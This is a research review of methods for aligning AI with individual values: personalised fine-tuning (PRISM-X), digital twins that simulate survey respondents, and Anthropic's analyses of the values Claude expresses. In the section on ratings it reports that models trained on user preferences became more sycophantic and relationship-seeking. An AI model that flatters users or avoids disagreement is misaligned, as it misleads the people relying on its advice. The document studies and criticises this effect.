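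Suppose a man prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one, while most people prefer the opposite. The first part of the loss falls if the model favours blunt answers when it has his vector. The second part pushes the generic vector towards bluntness too, but other users' choices push it back. Over the whole dataset, the generic vector comes to represent what people have in common, and the model can use it for new users who have no ratings.

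About 46 ratings are too few to learn a long vector for each person from scratch. The method therefore learns a small set of components that all users share and mixes them differently for each one:

e = V·w

V is the set of shared components, w is the list of weights for how much of each component the person gets, and e is the resulting vector. The study used ten components, so apart from what all users share, the model stores ten numbers about each person. A profile of Schwartz's value types also has ten numbers, but nobody has named what the model's ten numbers measure. The vector takes up the space of ten tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, compared with an average of 175 tokens for the demographic prompt and 581 for the prompt with a written profile.

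In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) also assume that people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions. They represent each person's reward function as a weighted sum of shared ones and infer the weights from ten responses by that person. In their human evaluation, the personalised responses won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default responses. This comparison alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from knowing the individual, because a model that had learned only what people in general like might also beat the default. The pooled model in PRISM-X makes it possible to separate these two sources of gain.

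### A small gain from knowing the individual

With four models, random choice would make each one the favourite 25% of the time.

| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic | Average first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
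| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | -3.6 points | -$0.22 | 262 characters |

Both fine-tuned models were trained on ratings that were two years old, yet people still clearly preferred them to the generic model, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general prefer. After full conversations, the personalised model would win an estimated 59% of comparisons with the generic model but only 51% with the pooled model, where 50% would mean no difference.

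The personalised model scored 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference. This small lead depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. Models failed to respond at some point in 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. The 1.5-point figure comes from a statistical correction for these failures. The lead was 0.9 points when the researchers instead removed the affected conversations, and 0.4 when they removed every participant who had encountered a failure. With a standard error of about 0.7, neither of these smaller leads would differ reliably from zero.

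There are several possible reasons for the small difference. People may agree about most of what makes a good response. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can pick up individual tastes indirectly, because people with different tastes ask different questions. If people who ask about scripture tend to like one style and people who ask about programming another, the model can learn to adapt to the question without knowing the user. About 46 ratings per person, many of them of similar responses, may also be too few to reveal much about someone's tastes, so a study with more ratings per person could find a larger benefit.

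Participants could not easily tell which model had adapted to them. When asked which response felt most personalised, they chose their favourite response in 79.4% of cases. The pooled model, which had no information about the user, scored nearly as high for personalisation as the personalised model. The prompted model, whose prompt included at least the user's age and gender, scored lowest. People apparently judged a response to be personal because they liked it, so their impression is poor evidence that a system has adapted to them.

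The prompted model's poor result is only weak evidence against written profiles in general, because the researchers used small models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the most advanced models. They report an average rating of 59 for prompts with a GPT-4o profile and 52 for those with demographics alone, but in their own regression the effect of the profile is less than one point. In the same regression, the larger Llama scored six points lower than the smaller one. The prompted model's responses were also the shortest.

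### How much of the preference was for length?

In PRISM, the researchers told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings. Models trained on those ratings nevertheless gave longer responses. An extra 100 characters in the first response was associated with 57% higher odds that it would be the favourite.

Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with length held constant. The odds of being the favourite, relative to the generic model, fell from 1.46 to 1.14 for the personalised model and from 1.31 to 1.02 for the pooled one, where 1 means no advantage. The lead in ratings also shrank, from 5.8 points to 3.3 for the personalised model and from 4.3 to 2.5 for the pooled one. The prompted model's disadvantage disappeared in first choices and rankings but not in ratings.

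The researchers conclude that personalisation has benefits beyond producing longer text, because the personalised model kept its lead over the generic one. The comparison with the pooled model is more relevant to that claim but less favourable. In first choices, the personalised model kept a larger advantage than the pooled model. In the rankings after full conversations, both models had the same odds, 1.19, so the remaining advantage there cannot come from knowledge of the individual. In ratings, the difference between them fell to 0.7 points.

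Holding length constant can also remove too much. Some people want a thorough answer, and a model that has learned to give them one has learned a real preference. The corrected figures exclude the benefit of a thorough answer along with any advantage that length gives regardless of quality, while the uncorrected figures count both as quality.

### Why people's ratings made the models more flattering

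To find out what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy, relationship-seeking, how specific the responses were, and how readily the model took a position. They define sycophancy as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a companion rather than a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences.

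| Trait | Change with fine-tuning (1–10 scale) | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Taking a position | -0.11 | No significant effect |

The estimates in the last column are adjusted for length and the other traits. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' advantage of nearly seven points over the other two. Greater specificity would account for about 2.2 points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7, so sycophancy and relationship-seeking together would make up about a quarter of the advantage. This assumes that the traits caused the higher ratings, which the study cannot prove. People may be friendlier to a model they like and get a friendlier response.

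The scores also come from a language model, GPT-5.4. The researchers checked that it gave similar scores when it read the same conversation several times, but this consistency does not show that people would distinguish warmth from flattery in the same way.

The mechanism is still plausible because it follows from the loss function. If people slightly prefer responses that agree with them, agreeable responses are more often the preferred response (y₁) than the rejected one (y₂), and training makes the model more likely to produce them. The next round of ratings then starts from a more agreeable model. Kirk and colleagues argue that this cycle helps explain why commercial chatbots were already sycophantic.

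This limits what ratings can reveal about values. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother skipped their mother's birthday and that she plans to stop speaking to him. One response says she has every right to be angry. Another asks whether he gave a reason. She sincerely prefers the first, but she may also believe that people should hear the other side before judging. A model trained on her choice would learn to take her side, and a value model inferred from it might represent her as valuing loyalty to herself over fairness. In their 2023 statements, participants often asked for AI that is factual, honest and unbiased, but their ratings also rewarded something else.

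The bias is in what people like at the moment of rating, so more data of the same kind would not correct it. Developers could ask for ratings again some weeks later, when a person knows how the advice turned out. They could also show people what a model has learned from their choices and let them reject it, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did. PRISM-X measured no effects beyond the session, but it cites other experiments in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. Conversation can also change the preferences that a rating is meant to record.

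### Do people still agree with what they wrote?

After the conversations, participants saw the statement on AI behaviour that they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. In the meantime, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

This is good evidence that people's broad wishes for AI are stable, but the question was easy to say yes to. People like to appear consistent, and a request for a polite and truthful assistant is hard to disown. The researchers also used no decoys, such as statements by other participants. When given the chance to edit their statements, 46.8% of participants did, changing 121 characters on average, or about one sentence. Some edits only corrected the wording, while others added exceptions or dropped a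 rule.

The themes of the statements changed little. When the researchers sorted the statements into 20 groups, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

None of this shows that people's ratings are equally stable, because participants didn't rate any of the same responses again. The personalised model's success is only weak evidence of stable ratings, since the pooled model did almost as well without using anyone's individual taste.

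### Different measures, different favourites

Even within one session, a participant's favourite model depended on how it was measured. Ratings and subscription prices gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. The researchers also recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening responses, and how much they wrote to each one. These behavioural measures matched the stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

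Behaviour is not necessarily the more accurate measure. Participants were told to talk with all four models, so writing to one first may have meant little. A person may also write more to a model because it misunderstood the question. Time spent with a model was a poor indicator of whether people liked it, so companies that infer preferences from attention have reason to be cautious.

Participants also rated six methods a system could use to learn about them, judging each on usefulness, comfort and the control they would keep. The table shows each method's average across the three ratings, calculated from the researchers' regression.

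| What the system would learn from | Acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of responses | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions and other physical reactions | 36 |

People preferred to be asked rather than have a system draw conclusions about them. They found chat history useful but worried about losing control. They were judging the methods from short descriptions, and had never experienced three of them in the study.

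The two most acceptable methods are written instructions and ratings. People can inspect written instructions, but prompts that drew on them did not improve the responses of the small models in this experiment. Ratings did improve the responses, but few people who approve of learning from ratings would expect a model to conclude that they enjoy flattery. Li and colleagues designed their method to use both written preferences and ratings where both are available, but PRISM-X did not test that combination.

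### Could simulated users have replaced the participants?

Finding 530 people from an old study and paying them for nearly an hour each is slow and expensive, so researchers who develop personalised models often test them on simulated users instead. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant, based on the person's demographics, statement on AI behaviour and description of their values.

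In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same type of topic before ranking the models. The researchers compared the rankings in 1,855 rounds without technical failures.

Averaged over everyone, the simulated popularity of the four models correlated with the human result at 0.99 in the first version of the simulation and 0.98 in the second. But a high correlation across four points is easy to get when one model is clearly unpopular and two are clearly popular. The version given real conversations also wrongly ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, and that comparison matters most to someone developing a personalised model.

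The results for individuals were much worse. For comparison, the researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking and checked it against the ranking the same person had given directly.

| Comparison with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
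| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

Four models form six pairs. A tau of 0.22 means the simulated user put about 61% of the pairs in the same order as the person, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would get 50%. People agreed with themselves on about 79% of the pairs.

A fairer test would compare the simulated users' predictions with one based only on what most people like, which is the same ranking for everyone: personalised, pooled, generic, prompted. Based on the study's estimates of how often each model beats each of the others, this fixed ranking would have an average tau of about 0.18. The simulated users that read real conversations did only slightly better, and those that held their own conversations did worse. The fixed ranking has the advantage of being based on real people's answers, but the comparison still suggests that simulating a specific person added very little.

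The self-consistency baseline of 0.57 measures how well people's answers to two ways of asking agree, not how stable their preferences are over time. People gave both sets of answers in the same session, minutes apart, so they could remember what they had just said. A second session some weeks later would probably produce a lower baseline, which would make the simulated users look less bad. The change of format between the two sets may already have lowered the baseline by adding some inconsistency.

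Some of the simulated users' errors had little to do with values. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first in its input. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real people showed only a slight preference for the model on the right. Researchers could reduce this bias by having the simulated user judge the same conversations in several orders and averaging the results.

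Simulated users also talked about different topics from real people. They chose well-worn subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent events that GPT-4o could not know about. This difference does not explain the poor predictions, because giving the simulated user the person's real opening message did not improve them.

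Simulated users were also much more sycophantic towards the model than real users. GPT-5.4 rated their sycophancy at 3.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.2 for real users, 90% of whom got the lowest possible score. The simulated users wrote polished messages and often recited their profiles, whereas people do not usually mention their stated values when they ask about something unrelated, such as a recipe.

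Such behaviour can distort a safety test. When real users became more flattering, the model tended to do so as well, but when simulated users did, it became less flattering. A developer who used simulated users to measure whether flattery escalates would therefore have got the wrong answer, even though the same simulation ranked the four models almost perfectly on average.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024 and were old by the time the study appeared. Newer models may simulate people better, and some researchers now train models specifically to match human behaviour. A description of a few sentences may also give any model too little information. Researchers build digital twins from hundreds of a person's own answers to try to provide more.

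## Twin-2K-500: simulating one person from hundreds of answers

A digital twin is a language model's simulation of a real person, based on a long record of that person's answers. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Columbia University surveyed 2,058 Americans and built a twin of each. The twins predicted answers left out of their records with 71.72% accuracy, compared with 81.72% for people's consistency with their own earlier answers when asked the same questions again. A later analysis found that predicting the average answer for everyone scores higher than the twins do, so a good score on this measure is weak evidence that a twin captures anything personal. Simulations built from long interviews do better, at least when the new questions are close to topics in the record.

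### Why consult a simulated person

A twin could answer for a person who cannot, such as an unconscious patient. Relatives often struggle to guess what such a patient would want. Some bioethicists proposed predicting the patient's wishes from those of similar people, but critics objected that this would ignore her own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a predictor that would use a language model trained on data about the individual patient.

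Twins could also represent people who are too busy to answer for themselves. Nobody can join every public consultation that affects them, and an AI developer cannot ask thousands of users about every draft response. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to stand in for individual members of a group looking for consensus. All these uses assume that the twin would answer as the person would.

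### How the twins were built and tested

Participants completed four online surveys in early 2025, which took about two and a half hours in total. The first three contained 500 questions. Toubia and colleagues put 412 of each person's answers into the twin's record. These covered demographics, personality (including empathy and concern for the environment), reasoning tests, and economic choices such as how much money to share. The researchers held back the other 88 answers, which came from classic experiments on judgement and a study of whether people would buy various products at given prices.

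Building a twin required no training. The researchers converted the record to text, put it in the prompt of GPT-4.1-mini, and had the model answer the 88 held-back questions as that person. A prediction on a yes-or-no question scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Other predictions earned partial credit:

accuracy = 1 - |twin's answer - person's answer| / range of the scale

If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her simulated twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 - 1/6, or 0.83. This partial credit is one reason random answers scored 59.17%. The fourth survey repeated the 88 questions two to four weeks after people first answered them, which gave the self-consistency baseline of 81.72%. Scores stayed between about 68% and 72% when the model, the format of the record or the instructions changed.

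On some questions, the twins tended to err in the same direction. One question offered a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the recipient as protection against a flu that kills 10% of those it affects. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did. In another task, about 45% of people supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of twins opposed them. Counting the twins' answers as votes would have given a badly wrong picture of what the group wanted.

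### Simulations from two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on society. Participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money.

The first version of the paper reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, a figure still widely quoted. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and now run their main simulations on Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method exactly matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes.

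| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, scored 59.3%, or 75% of the self-consistency baseline of 79.5%. The combined record reached 92% of that baseline. The gap between the two benchmarks is a better guide to what the personal record adds, and the combined record closed about two-thirds of it, a substantial gain.

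### Accuracy without individuality

Suppose 80 out of 100 people agree with a statement. If every person's digital twin answers "agree", the twins are right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 people who disagree. If people give the same answer 90% of the time when asked again, the twins' accuracy relative to that consistency is 80% divided by 90%, or 89%.

Now suppose that 20 twins in a second set answer "disagree", and that 12 of the 20 people they simulate do disagree. The second set is correct for those 12 people and for 72 of the people who agree, so its accuracy is 84%. This is only four points higher than the first set's accuracy, even though the second set identified most of the people who disagree.

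| Measure | Twins that always agree | Twins that find 12 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Average accuracy if twins are randomly reassigned to people | 80% | 68% |
| Correlation between twins' and people's answers | Undefined | 0.5 |

Randomly reassigning the twins to different people tests whether each twin matches its own person better than it matches others. Correlating the twins' answers with people's answers to a single question tests the same thing, but this correlation is undefined for the first set because its answers never vary. A correlation across many questions can be high even when the twins miss the differences between people, because nearly everyone rates some questions higher than others. The simplest safeguard is to report how well the average answer to each question predicts people's answers.

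Correlation still doesn't measure whether the twins' answers are too high or too extreme, so researchers who need the actual answers also have to check accuracy.

### What remains after removing the average

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) adds a missing baseline for Twin-2K-500, which predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question. In the paper's reconstruction of the original scoring, this baseline reached 75.56%, the twins 72.65%, and people's own repeated answers 81.63%. The baseline also beat the simulations in three other datasets.

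The baseline has an advantage because it relies on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not replace a twin on a question that nobody has answered. But it shows that a twin could score in the seventies without using any information about the person.

Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's, and correlated what was left:

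de-meaned R² = [correlation(person's answer - average, twin's answer - average)]²

This figure is the share of the variation around the average that the twins' answers can explain. Because participants had answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could also estimate how much of the variation was predictable. They attributed 38.8% to noise that changed from one survey to the next, 6.4% to some people's tendency to give higher or lower answers across all questions, and 54.8% to stable responses to particular questions. Any model could therefore explain at most 61.2% of the variation, and the twins explained 5.28%.

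The question-specific part matters most for a value model because it includes the views that distinguish one generally agreeable person from another. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, while the twins recovered about 10% and a version fine-tuned on other participants' answers recovered even less.

Results depended heavily on the topic. The question-specific information that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation around the average on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. A personality test and a few facts about someone's politics may help predict their view of a tax, but be of little use in predicting their answer to a probability puzzle.

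The twins' answers also seem not to reflect all the information about individuals in the records. A simple regression that used the same records explained 15.35% of the variation, although it was also trained on other participants' answers to each question, which the twins did not have.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person and compared its answers with the person's own.

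| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given a person's full record were not significantly more accurate, in the statistical sense, than twins given only demographics. The full record did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, so it helped somewhat to predict who would give higher or lower answers. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

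The twins' answers were also more favourable to technology than the participants' answers, showing greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. A developer who consulted the twins about how AI should behave would therefore probably underestimate people's objections.

Park and colleagues repeated one of these tests with better results. Their simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the real person on 73% of answers, compared with 64% for a simulation with no personal information. One likely reason is that their records were closer to the test questions. They had removed questions that overlapped substantially, but the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one test question in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Discarding 80% of each interview reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%,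 so a record's relevance may matter more than its length. But the two projects also used different models and scoring, and neither isolated the effect of relevance.

### Predicting averages and replacing respondents

A pollster needs only accurate averages, which are easier to predict than each voter's answers. Across 133 questions from the new studies, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between people's average answers and their twins' average answers. But Peng and colleagues found that the two averages differed significantly on 105 of 164 outcomes. By their rough calculation, the typical error was about as large as a ten-person poll's.

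*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested similar simulations on a panel of Dutch households. It used answers from before 2023 to predict later ones, with 500 people in each of two tasks. In the task that covered long-running topics such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when the prompt also contained a profile and relevant past answers. None of the twelve combinations of model and method exceeded 53.6%.

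Adding personal information brought the simulations much closer to the overall distribution of answers. The distance between the simulated and real distributions (zero means identical) fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.306 with the fullest GPT-5.4 prompt. Some improvement was to be expected, because without personal information the model gets the same prompt 500 times and tends to repeat itself. When the researchers sorted people into groups with similar answers, the simulations mostly failed to reproduce those groups. A company that used the simulations to identify types of customer, or a government that used them to find opposing camps, could be seriously misled.

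Jia and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for estimating how answers are distributed on questions with few options and broad agreement. A small human survey would already give a fairly clear result on such questions.

Researchers might still use twins to supplement a survey. Suppose 5,000 twins rate their support for a policy at 60 out of 100 on average, and 500 other people answer the same question alongside their own twins. If these people's answers average 4 points lower than their twins', the corrected estimate is 56. This method, called prediction-powered inference, can remove the twins' average bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if their answers also reflect differences between people. With unlimited twins, the variance can fall by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

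Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, calculated this for 12 of the experiments in Twin-2K-500. Because each experiment compared two groups of people, they measured the correlation within groups. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. Even the highest would reduce the number of people needed by at most 6.7%, so about 933 people plus their twins could replace 1,000 people. Making up for a 10% shortage of participants would require a correlation of about 0.32. In 500 simulated shortages for each experiment at its original size, the twins never made up for the missing participants.

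One experiment tested framing, the well-known tendency to take more risk when a choice is described in terms of losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, so the twins seem to have reproduced the average effect well. But within groups, the correlation between people's choices and their twins' choices was 0.003, so the twins carried almost no information about who would take the gamble.

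Wang and colleagues also tested six models on how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, an easier case because party membership was directly relevant to the questions. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.222, and the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. These results support using twins to draft questions and plan a study, while still collecting the evidence from people.

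### Deciding in someone's place

Even an accurate prediction of what someone would choose does not give a machine the authority to choose for them. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates prediction from authority in substituted judgment, the principle that a surrogate should decide as an incapacitated patient would have done. The principle combines the factual question of what the patient would have decided with the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A twin can help only with the factual question, and none of the studies above tested twins on real treatment decisions.

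The item-average problem is especially serious here. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains, personalised predictors were a response to the worry that decisions about a patient would reflect correlations in the population rather than her own values. The same worry applies to a twin that mostly gives the average person's answer, and its personal label makes the problem harder to notice. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues that such concerns are no reason to abandon the idea. A twin would also only have to do better than relatives' guesses, which may be poor. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare both with patients' own choices.

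Choices with consequences may be harder to predict than opinions. In Park and colleagues' economic games, participants decided how much real money to share with others or entrust to them. Predictions from the combined record had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average for everyone had an error of 0.28, and participants' choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Hours of self-description therefore gave no advantage over the sample average in predicting how generously someone would act. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

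Group decisions need a different test. Jarrett and colleagues consider a person well represented if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if she had taken part. This test makes sense when her contribution can change the outcome. But if a vote is 70 to 30, a representative that votes against her wishes would still pass the test, so researchers should also check whether it expressed her view.

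*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes between simulating someone to inform a decision and acting in that person's name. *From Role to Person* (2026) would allow a twin to offer an absent colleague's perspective but never to commit that colleague to anything. A wrong answer can still mislead people, but the colleague can correct it before it becomes a commitment. Such correction is uncommon because, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people usually cannot see or change their simulations. Showing participants their twins' answers and letting them reject any they disown would test whether they endorse what their twins say, which matching survey answers does not.

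## Claude's conversations: the values a deployed system expresses

Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, has studied which values appear in Claude's responses to ordinary users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) found 3,307 different values and reported that Claude supported users' values far more often than it resisted them. A follow-up in July 2026 found modest differences between models and between languages. A Claude model identified the values in both studies. The researchers did not ask users in either study what they valued or whether the conversation had helped them.

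### Why observation differs from testing

Testers can give different models the same questions. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, for example, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 55 items from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. Testers can also focus on hard cases. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog generated scenarios that force a model to favour one value over another. But test questions may be unlike anything users ask, and a model may respond differently to someone with a stake in the answer.

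Real conversations avoid both problems, but people tell an assistant only what they think it needs to know. Suppose a man recovering from a stroke writes that his independence matters more to him than anything, and asks Claude to help him turn down his sister's offer to pay for a carer. Claude writes a warm but firm refusal. The conversation doesn't show whether he has thought the decision through or is too proud to accept help. The only record of his values is one sentence, whereas in an experiment he could have completed a values questionnaire first.

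### From conversations to labels

Huang and colleagues started with about 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate how much subjective judgement each conversation required, on a four-level scale from questions like what the capital of France is to questions like whether to become a vegetarian. They kept the 308,210 conversations in the top two levels.

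Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's responses, each in one to four words. Huang and colleagues define a value broadly, as any normative consideration that seems to influence a response, which includes qualities of good work, such as clarity, as well as moral concerns. The labelling model had to look for values that Claude endorsed, introduced or implied by redirecting a request.

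The model followed a stricter rule for users, partly to protect their privacy, and listed only values they had stated. If a woman choosing between a resort and a campsite for a family reunion says she wants to strengthen family bonds, the model lists "family bonds". It would not infer from her remarks about prices that she also wants to include poorer relatives. Because of this rule, 54.9% of the conversations had no label for the user's values, compared with 1.4% for Claude's.

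The most common values in Claude's responses were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others were unusually common in particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, but over half of the total were practical and intellectual values, which are less prominent in lists drawn up for people.

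### Support, reframing and resistance

With a separate prompt, the model classified how Claude responded to values the user stated or strongly implied. Reframing means Claude accepted the user's concern but offered a different perspective on it. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes conversations where the user expressed no values.

| Claude's response | Share of subjective conversations | Share where the user expressed values |
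|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude therefore supported the user's values in about two-thirds of the conversations that contained any. Reframing was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance was most typical when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", usually while trying to obtain harmful or explicit content. Because the prompt counted every refusal as strong resistance, this category consists mostly of Claude declining requests rather than arguing with users about their values.

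The figure for support has a similar weakness. When users asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post, the labelling model often recorded strong support for the values in the text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that when Claude writes a prayer for someone, it isn't clear that "religious devotion" is one of Claude's values.

### How people checked the labels

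Six reviewers checked the model's labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They considered which values they would have listed themselves, then judged whether the labels covered these without reading too much into the conversation. They approved the labels for Claude's values in 98.8% of cases, for users' values in 93.8%, and for the type of response in 90.0%.

These rates are high, but approving a label is easier than producing the same one independently, and "helpfulness" would fit almost any conversation with an assistant. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often two reviewers agreed, so the 98.8% cannot be compared with agreement between humans. The sample was also too small to test rare categories. At the rate in the main study, only two or three of the 80 conversations would contain strong resistance.

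A stricter check would have reviewers label conversations without seeing the model's output. It could also mix labels from a different conversation in with the real ones, like the decoys in *AI and My Values*.

### Comparing models and languages

Conversations with different models are hard to compare because people use the models for different things. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of its subjective conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues describe Opus as more "values-laden" and say that the tendency persists when the task is similar. In their figures, however, Opus strongly resisted less often than the mostly Sonnet main sample in both creative writing (7.9% of conversations versus 9.4%) and software development (zero versus 0.7%). Opus's higher overall rate may therefore reflect what people asked it to do.

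Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, the follow-up from July 2026, covered 309,815 subjective conversations from two weeks in May 2026. There were roughly 5,000 for each combination of model and language, across three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones, and a Claude model marked each as present or absent in every conversation. The model also recorded the task, the topic and the user's values, and the researchers adjusted for differences in these.

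They then used a statistical technique to find values that tend to appear together, and arranged these groups along four axes. A response that expresses many values like encouragement and few like accuracy is near the warm end of the warmth-to-rigour axis.

| Axis | Models that leaned towards each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Opus 4.7 | Arabic; English |
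| Warmth or rigour | Sonnet 4.6; Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Opus 4.7; Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | English; Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Opus 4.7; Opus 4.6 | Dutch; Indonesian |

Candour here means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, while execution means delivering a polished, confident result. Opus 4.7 more often warned users about risks unprompted and criticised their work, and Sonnet 4.6 more often joked, comforted and praised.

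The differences between models are small. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was on average 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time. Differences between the three models would explain about 3% of the variation on that axis.

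The axes also leave out most of the detail. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that all four together explain about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 values varied equally and independently, any four axes would explain about 1%, so the patterns are real features of the labels. But Claude can still express very different values in two conversations that have the same position on every axis.

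Differences in the values Claude expresses across languages could have practical consequences. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The researchers don't know whether the differences come from the amount of training data, the kind of text available in each language or conventions of politeness. They also don't know which differences users want. Statistical controls can account only for what the labels record, so they may miss differences in tone, age or profession between people who write in different languages or choose different models.

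### When a model labels its own family

The Decoder adds that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the comparison, assigned the labels. If its own style serves as the baseline, Sonnet 4.6 might under-label warmth in its own responses or exaggerate the caution of Opus 4.7. It might also label polite Hindi verb forms as warm when Hindi speakers would find them merely correct. The researchers translated 800 conversations into eight languages to test for language bias but could not rule out remaining effects.

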